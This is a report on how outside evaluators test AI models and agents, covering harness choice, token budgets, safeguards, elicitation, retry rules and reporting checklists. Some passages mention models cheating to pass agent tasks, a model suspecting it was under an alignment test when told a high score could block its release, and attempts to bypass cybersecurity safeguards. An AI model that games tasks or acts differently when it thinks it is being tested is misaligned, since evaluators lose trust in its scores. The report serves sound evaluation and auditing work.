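A score can be far too low and still lead to the same decision. If METR had counted all the cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as success and removed the broken tasks, the model's time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. This would not have changed METR's judgment, because it considered even a horizon of 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

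Near a threshold, a much smaller error can matter. If a company's policy requires extra protection for any model that can do a quarter of the tasks on a test, AISI's hypothetical model would fall far below the threshold with 2 million tokens (5%) and above it with 50 million (30%). A company that tested only with the smaller budget would wrongly skip the extra protection, even though both scores are correct for their token budgets.

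Reassuring judgments based on forecasts can also become outdated quickly, even if the original measurements were sound. In November 2025, METR extended the trend for OpenAI's models and estimated that, at worst, they would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. In March 2026, it measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This does not refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, and the uncertainty range for Mythos Preview includes 13 hours.

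People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score. Success in all 12 runs does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company. AISI concluded more narrowly that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Results from one simulated network cannot establish the first ability, but they are fairly direct evidence of the second, although the configuration mistake weakens that evidence.

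How well a test supports a risk judgment depends on which attacker it represents. The person in the GAO's example used commercial services with their safeguards on. To estimate what such a person can do, an evaluator should leave the safeguards on and measure how often attempts to get around them succeed. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore more restrictive than Sol with safeguards on, although it is more capable with them off. The Zero Energy result alone would greatly overstate how much help an ordinary customer could get.

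A criminal group may have more money and patience. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a $10 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs an average of $200, so a score of 5% is not very reassuring if the attacker can retry unnoticed. AISI and Irregular suggest reporting this cost per success at several budgets. As the budget grows, the cost tends to fall at first because more attempts succeed, then rise when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants to minimize the cost would abandon those attempts and start again, while one with a single valuable target might spend far more.

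A foreign intelligence service could use stolen weights, specialists to build a harness and people to guide the agent. Public tests rarely include all three. Zero Energy had the safeguards off, as such a service could, but used no human help and had running costs that almost anyone could afford. Few attackers have that combination today, because developers offer the strongest models only with safeguards on. AISI expects access to such capabilities to spread over time, and open-weight models have no filters to remove. A test that overstates the danger from today's customers may therefore be a fair estimate of the danger once many more people have access.

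### The likely direction of each error

The table gives the most likely effect of each part of the setup. "Too low" means the evaluator reports less ability than the model or product has. Best-case capability is the most a capable attacker could get from the model's weights. Product behavior is what a customer gets with the usual settings and safeguards.

| Part of the setup | Best-case capability | Product behavior |
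|---|---|---|
| Provider loses or shortens answers, or compresses the model too much | Too low | Too low if the product uses a different endpoint; no error if it has the same fault |
| Endpoint serves a different model | Usually too low; too high if the replacement is stronger | Either direction |
| Wrong chat template, lost reasoning or rejected tool calls | Too low | Too low, unless the product has the same fault |
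| Harness | Usually too low; a specialist harness may add its designers' knowledge | Either direction if it differs from the product's harness |
| Small token budget | Too low, especially for long tasks and new models | Too low if customers get more tokens |
| Large token budget | Little error | Too high if customers get fewer tokens |
| Safeguards on | Too low | Correct |
| Safeguards off | Correct | Too high for harmful requests |
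| API used in place of a chatbot | Little error | Slightly too high for knowledge and reasoning; either direction for conduct |
| Broken or unclear tasks | Too low | Too low |
| Leaked answers or undetected cheating | Too high | Too high |
| No defenders, or better starting access than intended | Too high as an estimate of success in real attacks | Too high as an estimate of success in real attacks |
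| Lost replies counted as refusals | Too low for harmful requests | Too low for harmful requests, so the product looks safer than it is |

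## Which setup should an outside evaluator use?

An evaluator who tests agents can choose the harness in four main ways, and each suits a different question.

| Design | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed harness for all models | Which model does best in this harness | Whether the order holds in other harnesses, and how much each model could do in a better one |
| The best available harness for each model | How much each model can do when someone works hard to help it | Whether a gap comes from the models or from better tuning |
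| Several harnesses crossed with several models | How much of a gap comes from the model, the harness or the match between them | What would happen in a harness outside the test |
| Two scores, one from a standard harness and one from a harness the developer chooses | How the model compares with others, and how well it does in the setup its developer prefers | Whether a third harness would do better still |

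### The case for fixed and crossed designs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that agent scores cannot be used to compare models unless the evaluator names the harness and either keeps it the same for every model or varies it deliberately. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repair, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in one standard harness. Switching from that harness to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. A reader who compared its Claude Code score with a rival's score in the standard harness could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

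In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every model in every harness. The smallest useful version has two models and two harnesses. The tasks, time limits and scoring stay the same, but the harnesses have to differ in a way likely to affect the results, such as how they condense old messages or report errors.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a grid with three models, three harness configurations and 100 software repairs. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the models' order reversed in six of nine cases.

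The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. If the three models were equally good, chance would reverse 4.5 of the nine on average, and some of the gaps behind the reversals were only half a point. The harness effect is larger than chance would easily produce, but the configurations ranged from a deliberately bare one, without retries, to one with self-checks and rollback. The experiment is a good reason to report which harness was used, but it provides less evidence about how often two competent harnesses would rank models differently.

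A fixed harness may favor the models it happens to suit. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection, and recommend disclosure rather than a single harness for the whole field. Another objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial, because people always use the two together. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is true of deployment, but a ranking of models is only informative if it isolates what the model contributes. That is a good answer for rankings, but it doesn't help with dangerous capabilities, because an attacker has no reason to use the common harness.

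### Can one harness serve every model?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in *Finding the Right Fit*. They tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex, each with its own developer's models. Every harness requested high reasoning effort and kept most of its other settings at their defaults. The table shows results on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

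| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

With OpenHands as the common harness, an evaluator would have put Claude 8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but with Pi, 30 points behind. Only one run per task counted, and Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, less than its standard error, so the study does not show that Claude is really better there. But the gap between the models shifted by 38 points between the two harnesses, about three times the standard error of that shift. Even allowing for this being the most extreme contrast in the table, the choice of harness clearly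 helped one model more than the other.

Some harnesses are much fairer than others when every model has to use the same one. The openJiuwen agent had the highest average score across the five models on all three benchmarks. On the two that cover general terminal use and professional work, every model scored within 3.5 points of its best harness when it ran in openJiuwen. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude scored 16 points lower in openJiuwen than in its best harness. Li and colleagues also built the openJiuwen agent themselves from a framework's parts, and on two of the three benchmarks it showed the model how much time was left, which may have given it an advantage.

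The developer's own harness was not reliably the best choice either. Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score with Codex. The second number in a two-score report is therefore a useful check that the evaluator hasn't overlooked something, but it doesn't show the most a model can do. A developer also wants a high score on a programming test that customers will read, but may benefit from a low score on a hacking test because it could avoid having to take extra precautions. For dangerous capabilities, an evaluator should therefore look for a better harness even after testing the one the developer recommends.

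Some of what looks like a poor match between model and harness comes from ordinary faults. Pi's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks ended stuck in a command that never returned. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 left an image editor waiting for input in both Pi and openJiuwen. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi found the cause and finished in 11 minutes. In Pi, Kimi received no further output and ran out of time. OpenHands ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failed action, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit without its required content. A time limit or a clearer error message might have rescued some of these runs, so an evaluator measuring ability should fix such faults before concluding that a model can't do the work.

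### Tuning without fitting the test

An evaluator who fixes faults and improves prompts separately for each model may end up with a setup that works only on the test tasks.

Keeping the best score from several prompts can inflate a result through luck alone. If two runs of the same setup disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's software repairs, one run on 50 tasks has a random error of about 3.6 percentage points. An evaluator who tries 20 equally good prompts and keeps the best score will then report a score about 7 points too high on average.

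AISI published a protocol for this work in July 2025. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so skipping it is not a safe alternative. Guidance for outside evaluators from a network of ten governments and blocs, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), adopts the protocol's separation of tasks and suggests sizes for each set. Together they give roughly this procedure:

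1. Choose a baseline to improve on, and decide in advance which analysis will show whether a change helped.
2. Divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.
3. Run a small pilot on the exploratory tasks and read what the model does.
4. On the tuning tasks, repair egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompts and harness changes that might help. Keep a record of what changed, why, and what happened, including the changes that failed.
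5. Freeze the setup, run it on the final tasks, and report that score. Nobody looks at those tasks during tuning.

The suggested percentages are awkward for agent tests. A quarter of a 100-task benchmark is 25 tasks, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The guidance formally leaves agent tests out of scope, but says many of its practices apply to them. It also calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set matters more. An evaluator with few tasks can tune on a smaller share, or on a different set of similar tasks, as METR does.

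Some failures will remain when the final run starts. METR (2024) recommends sorting them by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure, such as a cut-off instruction or a refusal that a little extra training would remove, doesn't reflect ability. The evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, or even count it as a success. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, still counts as a failure. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix for one task could harm another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause careless mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can either patch these failures during the final run or work on them beforehand and accept whatever remains.

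METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Counting a failed run as a success is also a very generous assumption, since the agent might have failed later for another reason. Repairing the fault and rerunning takes more work but requires less judgment. METR's warning signs are useful under either rule. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones suggests that the evaluator has fitted the setup to the tuning tasks. If reruns and exclusions lower a dangerous-capability score considerably, someone may be gaming the evaluation.

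### Checks before the full run

A full run can cost thousands of dollars, and most of the faults that would spoil it show up in a few cheap tests.

The evaluator should begin by reproducing a known score at the developer's own endpoint. A cheap public benchmark is better for this than a handful of exploratory tasks, which can reveal a broken setup but not a moderate loss in performance. If the developer reports 80% on GPQA-Diamond, one run of its 198 questions should normally score within about 6 points of that. A larger gap means that something differs, perhaps only the prompt, and the evaluator should identify it before continuing. Published scores on agent benchmarks apply to a particular harness, so the evaluator needs the same harness to reproduce them. An evaluator who plans to use another host can then repeat the test there and check which model that host is serving.

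The evaluator should then confirm that the settings took effect. Running a few questions at low and high reasoning effort should produce clearly different amounts of text. The evaluator should also look for hidden limits. OpenHands would have capped replies at 16,000 tokens on the connection Li and colleagues used, so they raised the limit to 128,000. They also configured their gateway to use only each developer's own service. Even so, DeepSeek's service passed the images in four tasks to a different DeepSeek model, because the one under test could not read them.

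The evaluator then runs a small pilot and reads the transcripts of failed runs, which are full records of what the agent wrote and did. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use among them (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). The evaluator also needs to read a sample of successful runs, since the agent may have succeeded by cheating.

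As the last step before the full run, the evaluator should write down a rule for errors and retries. Without one, they will be tempted to rerun whatever looks disappointing. If a model succeeds half the time and every failed task gets a second try, its score rises to 75%. The rule should require evidence of a fault, such as a dropped connection or a crashed test machine, and never allow a rerun because of a wrong answer alone. Li and colleagues reran tasks after infrastructure failures, counted the last run, and scored a task as zero if that run produced no result. But they classified broken connections to the model as harness failures, and such breaks interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi. An evaluator who wants to measure what Kimi can do would have to rerun all 25.

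### An invented audit

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. Suppose a government agency will require extra security for a new closed model if it can complete at least 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The auditor has $8,000, 120 private tasks, and a version of the model with its safeguards off.

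Two harnesses look suitable. The lean one costs $5 per attempt and the elaborate one $20. Li and colleagues found a similar difference for GPT-6 Astra, which cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. Testing the new model and two older ones in both harnesses, with three attempts at every task, would cost $27,000. It would also show how the models compare, which the agency did not ask about.

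The auditor instead sets aside 4 tasks for exploration, 36 for tuning and 80 for the final score, and spends the money as follows.

| Stage | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and exploration | various | $600 |
| Compare the two harnesses on the tuning tasks | 72 | $900 |
| Repair the lean harness and retest it | 36 | $180 |
| Double its token budget | 36 | $360 |
| Try two new prompts | 72 | $720 |
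| Final run in the tuned harness, three attempts per task | 240 | $2,400 |
| Final run in a standard $5 harness, three attempts per task | 240 | $1,200 |
| Reserve | – | $1,640 |

On the tuning tasks, the lean harness first scores 42% and the elaborate one 47%. The transcripts show that several attempts in the lean harness hung on a command that had no time limit. Adding a limit raises the lean harness's score to 56%, and doubling the token budget raises it to 61%. Neither new prompt helps, so the auditor records the results and drops both prompts.

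On the final tasks, the tuned harness scores 54%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 65%. The drop from 61% is small enough to be chance. The whole interval lies above 30%, so the agency can conclude that the model exceeds that level, provided the successes are genuine. The auditor does not need to widen the interval for other possible harnesses, because one working setup is enough to show that the model can do the tasks. The standard harness scores 34%, with an interval of 24% to 44%, which includes 30% and so would not have settled the question. The agency uses this harness to compare the new model with earlier ones that it tested in the same way.

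If the tuned harness had reached only 20%, the interval would have been about 11% to 29%, just below the threshold. But that interval applies to only one harness, and the model might do better in another. The auditor should then spend the $1,640 reserve on the elaborate harness, where it would pay for one attempt at each of the 80 final tasks. If both scores were low, the auditor could conclude only that two reasonable setups had failed to get the model over the threshold.

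If the agency wanted to know whether the new model was better than a rival, tuning would matter less and treating the two models equally would matter more. Running both models once in each harness on the 80 final tasks would cost $4,000. A lead in both harnesses would be much better evidence than a lead in one.

Now suppose a hospital plans to buy a coding assistant that the developer has built around this model, and asks how often the assistant will finish the jobs the hospital's engineers give it. AISI reports a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but no settled method for doing so. Most of the choices in the audit would change. The auditor would test the assistant itself, with its default settings and safeguards, on tasks from the hospital's backlog. The auditor would not tune the setup, so every task could count toward the score. A refusal, a timeout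 or a lost connection would count as a failure, unless an engineer would normally just retry. The auditor would also spread the test over a few weeks, since the developer can change the product at any time. With 120 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is probably precise enough for deciding whether to buy the assistant.

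## What must a report disclose for others to repeat the evaluation?

An outsider can repeat a test only if the original evaluator published the setup, and most academic papers leave out much of it. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They retrieved the full text of about a quarter of these papers and used a language model to extract the setup details. Of the full-text papers, 18.4% stated when the tests took place, and 21.2% of those that tested models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

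About 72% of papers described how the model was prompted, but among papers that tested models able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every applicable setting that the researchers looked for. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

Papers in leading medical journals report basic details more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues (2025), who checked 159 such papers. About 97% named the model version and 51% gave the test date, but only 6% reported whether the model had web access. All these figures describe academic papers and may not apply to specialist evaluators such as METR.

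### Why the test date matters

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

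When a paper gave no test date, the researchers generally assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. The best models were gaining about 12.5 points a year, so each month of error in this assumption changes a paper's lag by about one point. The overall median lag would be 14.84 points if the tests in undated papers had taken place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they had taken place a year before publication.

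The figure of 3.52 may be low because researchers typically finish testing much more than six months before they publish. In that case, many of them chose fairly current models that became outdated during writing and review. Another possible explanation is that researchers who record the date also tend to choose better models. Papers that give a date are unusual in other ways too, since 28% of medical papers gave one but only 5% of programming papers did.

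The median lag is positive under every assumption about dates, so the typical paper tests a model that is behind the best. But four in five papers leave out the date, so we can't tell whether that lag is closer to 4 points or 15.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. When a paper named only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor counted the model as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The median lag fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points when they instead inferred the version from the date.

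### The VERSIO-AI checklist

To improve reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI. It asks authors to report:

1. the exact model identifier
2. the provider and access method
3. the dates of the test
4. the model's tier within its family, and why they chose it
5. whether their claim concerns the best models, models in ordinary use or one tier
6. any human or other comparison
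7. whether reasoning was on
8. the reasoning effort or budget
9. tools and retrieval
10. the harness and the structure of multi-turn tests
11. the prompting strategy
12. sampling settings and the number of runs per question
13. how well the conclusions match the evidence

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject any paper that fails items 1, 5 or 7, which together take about two sentences to report. However, the checklist's separate specification bases rejection on items 1 and 3, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The evaluation date should be among the required items, because their estimate depends heavily on it and because readers can use it to check whether an endpoint had a known fault that week.

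The checklist is mainly for studies that give an existing model an applied task. Its item titles mention the harness but not its version, and they leave out failed requests, an agent's total token budget, the marking rule and numerical precision. Version 1.2 is a proposal that Gringras and Salahshoor opened for 60 days of comments, and nobody has to follow it unless a journal or funder adopts it.

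### Other reporting standards

Two other lists, both voluntary, cover some of what VERSIO-AI leaves out. One is in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and the other is in guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Detail | VERSIO-AI | International Network | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
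| Endpoint and API version | Access method only | Known serving details; API version not listed | Not listed |
| Model version | Exact identifier | Yes | Model and reasoning setting |
| Test date | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harness | Yes, but version not listed | Exact revision of the evaluation code | Yes, including changes between evaluations |
| Budget | Reasoning budget | Reasoning effort and number of trials | Turns, tokens, time and cost |
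| Errors and retries | Not listed | Problems found and any repairs | Attempts and retries |
| Safeguards | Not listed | On or off, and why | Yes |

OpenAI's list is the most useful for agent tests but has no entry for the provider, perhaps because the company expects evaluators to use its own endpoint. None of the three lists includes the API version, but evaluators should record it because it can determine whether an agent keeps its earlier reasoning.

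OpenAI also wants each report to state whether it compares systems, estimates the most a system can do, or tests safeguards. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, the report should describe it as the score at that budget rather than as the limit of the model's ability.

The US standards institute NIST has drafted its own guidance, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers tests of both language models and agents and includes a section on analyzing and reporting results. The International Network refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on harness design and the sealed-off environments agents run in. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, but the International Network's July guidance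 still linked to the January draft.

STREAM is a proposed standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) lists 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to judge published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses them to judge three reports from spring 2025. STREAM has no legal force, and its first version covers only chemical and biological tests, so an evaluator of hacking or software skills would have to adapt it.

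The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary too, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure) and external validity (the result also holds outside the test). An evaluator can't meet these requirements without recording the provider, harness and budget. But a general requirement of reproducibility leaves more room for disagreement than a list of fields to report.

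AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, concerns the evaluators themselves. The forum's founding members include METR, the research organization RAND and a Princeton group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, though this does not make them law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated in December 2025.

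In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they publish a critical report. Such ties and worries could affect which results an evaluator publishes, but they would not appear in a complete list of test settings. A report therefore also needs to disclose who paid for the work, who could edit it and what ties the evaluator has to the developer.

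### A sample record

Suppose an evaluator tests Heron 2, an open-weight model, through the provider Northgate (both invented). The agent attempts 200 software repairs three times each and succeeds in 366 of 600 attempts, or 61% (95% interval about 55% to 67%). The evaluator publishes this record with the score.

| Field | Entry | Fault a reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Performance through Northgate in this harness, not the most Heron 2 can do | A conclusion that goes beyond the test |
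| Model | `heron-2-2026-09-10` in every request and reply | A name that moved to a newer version |
| Access | Northgate's own endpoint, without a gateway | A gateway that lost settings or changed hosts |
| API | Version 2; harness sends earlier reasoning back each turn | Reasoning lost between turns |
| Dates | November 3–6, 2026 | A known outage or an update during the test |
| Serving details | 8-bit weights, according to Northgate; chat template and engine unknown | Too much compression; an outdated template |
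| Identity check | Sample outputs from first and last day; no significant difference | A change of model or software during the test |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort; low effort used 70% less text in a pilot | An ignored effort setting |
| Harness | Lark 3.2, code revision `9f41c2e`; native tool calls | A later upgrade that changed scores |
| Tools | Shell and file editor; no internet | Agents that downloaded the published repair |
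| Test machines | 16 gigabytes of memory, enforced; two-hour limit | Crashes or slow machines that caused failures |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt; 14 attempts reached it and failed | A limit that was too low |
| Output | Median of 38,000 tokens written per attempt | Shortened answers or reduced reasoning |
| Failed requests | 412 of 24,180; up to four retries each | An unreliable endpoint |
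| Reruns | 9 attempts, all after lost connections; 6 then succeeded | Reruns of disappointing results |
| Tool calls | Parser rejected 1.3% | A mismatch between model and parser |
| Marking | All hidden tests must pass; 5 successes by cheating counted as failures | A lenient or faulty scorer |
| Logs and code | Public for 150 tasks; 50 tasks secret | Faults that no other field covers |
| Terms | Evaluator paid; Northgate did not review the report | Outside influence on the findings |

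Readers need the counts to recalculate the score under different rules, though none of the alternatives changes it much here. Counting the five cheating attempts as successes gives 371 of 600, or 61.8%. Leaving out the 14 attempts that reached the token limit gives 366 of 586, or 62.5%. Counting the nine lost connections as failures instead of rerunning them gives 360 of 600, or 60%.

Suppose a second evaluator repeats the test a month later and gets 47%. The model name, tasks and code revision match the record, but the agent writes a median of 17,000 tokens per attempt, less than half the recorded figure. The second evaluator used a gateway, so they send a few tasks directly to Northgate and get the longer answers again. The gateway had dropped the reasoning-effort setting. If the first evaluator had published only the model's name and the score, the second might have concluded that Northgate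 had made the model worse.

Some entries in a record will be based on what others report, and some will be unknown. An evaluator should write "according to the provider" or "unknown" rather than omit the field, because a reader can't tell whether an omitted field was unknown or forgotten.

### Published logs and code

The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of what the model received and produced, because no list of fields can cover every possible fault. If a second model marked the answers, the evaluator should keep that model's logs too. The Network also recommends labeling each run as debugging, tuning or final. If the evaluator publishes these labels, readers can check that the reported score comes from the planned final run and not from the best of several trials.

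Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes one of the more open systems, in which anyone can read the prompt, reply and score for every question on most benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself. On the hub, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, worse than guessing, because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. With these logs, a reader can separate misformatted answers from wrong ones and rescore the test.

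Epoch AI's published code is extremely close to the code it ran but may differ slightly. In February 2025, Epoch AI planned to publish the exact code revision used for each run soon, and its hub still lists this as a future plan. The hub also lists the temperature setting as each API's default. Companies can change their defaults, so an evaluator should record the actual value.

Logs are especially valuable once a developer retires a closed model, because nobody outside the company can then rerun the test, even with a complete record of the setup. Outsiders can still use the logs to rescore the old answers under a new rule, look for cheating or count the replies that the endpoint cut off. With an open-weight model, they can also rerun the test, provided that someone has kept the weights, the chat template and a working copy of the serving software.

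### Secret tasks

Publishing logs can spoil a benchmark, because developers may later train on the questions and answers. Epoch AI blocks bots from its log viewer for this reason. For FrontierMath, it shows logs for only ten public questions. It withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, another mathematics benchmark, because of copyright discussions.

Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. AISI summarizes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological or cyber threats and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

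An evaluator who keeps the tasks secret can still publish a full description of the setup, a few sample tasks and the number of failures of each kind. They can also publish a hash of the task files, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits them. A second evaluator who later gets the files under a confidentiality agreement can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed.

Alternatively, one trusted body could keep the tasks and test everyone's models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. This keeps the comparison fair, but outsiders have to trust NIST's setup. NIST should therefore publish the same record as any other evaluator.

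### What only the developer can see

For a closed model, evaluators would have only the developer's word for the serving details in the sample record. Developers also hide most of their models' reasoning, which can affect how an evaluator interprets a score. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to interpret the result cautiously.

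In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues at 27 other institutions proposed giving auditors secure access to private information. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarizes their concerns that auditors usually have only public APIs and rarely see training data, model code or training documentation. Auditors also tend to examine a model alone rather than as part of the product people use.

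Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes Level 1 as testing with limited access, similar to the outside evaluations AI companies already allow. At Level 4, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods designed to work even if it tried to deceive them. With greater access, an auditor could replace "according to the provider" in the record with direct evidence, such as server settings or routing logs.

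The public still could not repeat an audit that relies on confidential evidence. Confidentiality agreements can also keep that evidence out of the report, as when Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators inside AI companies to disclose their methods, findings, type of access and terms of work. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluation organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. A second team with the same access could then repeat the confidential parts of the first team's work and publish whether it got the same result.
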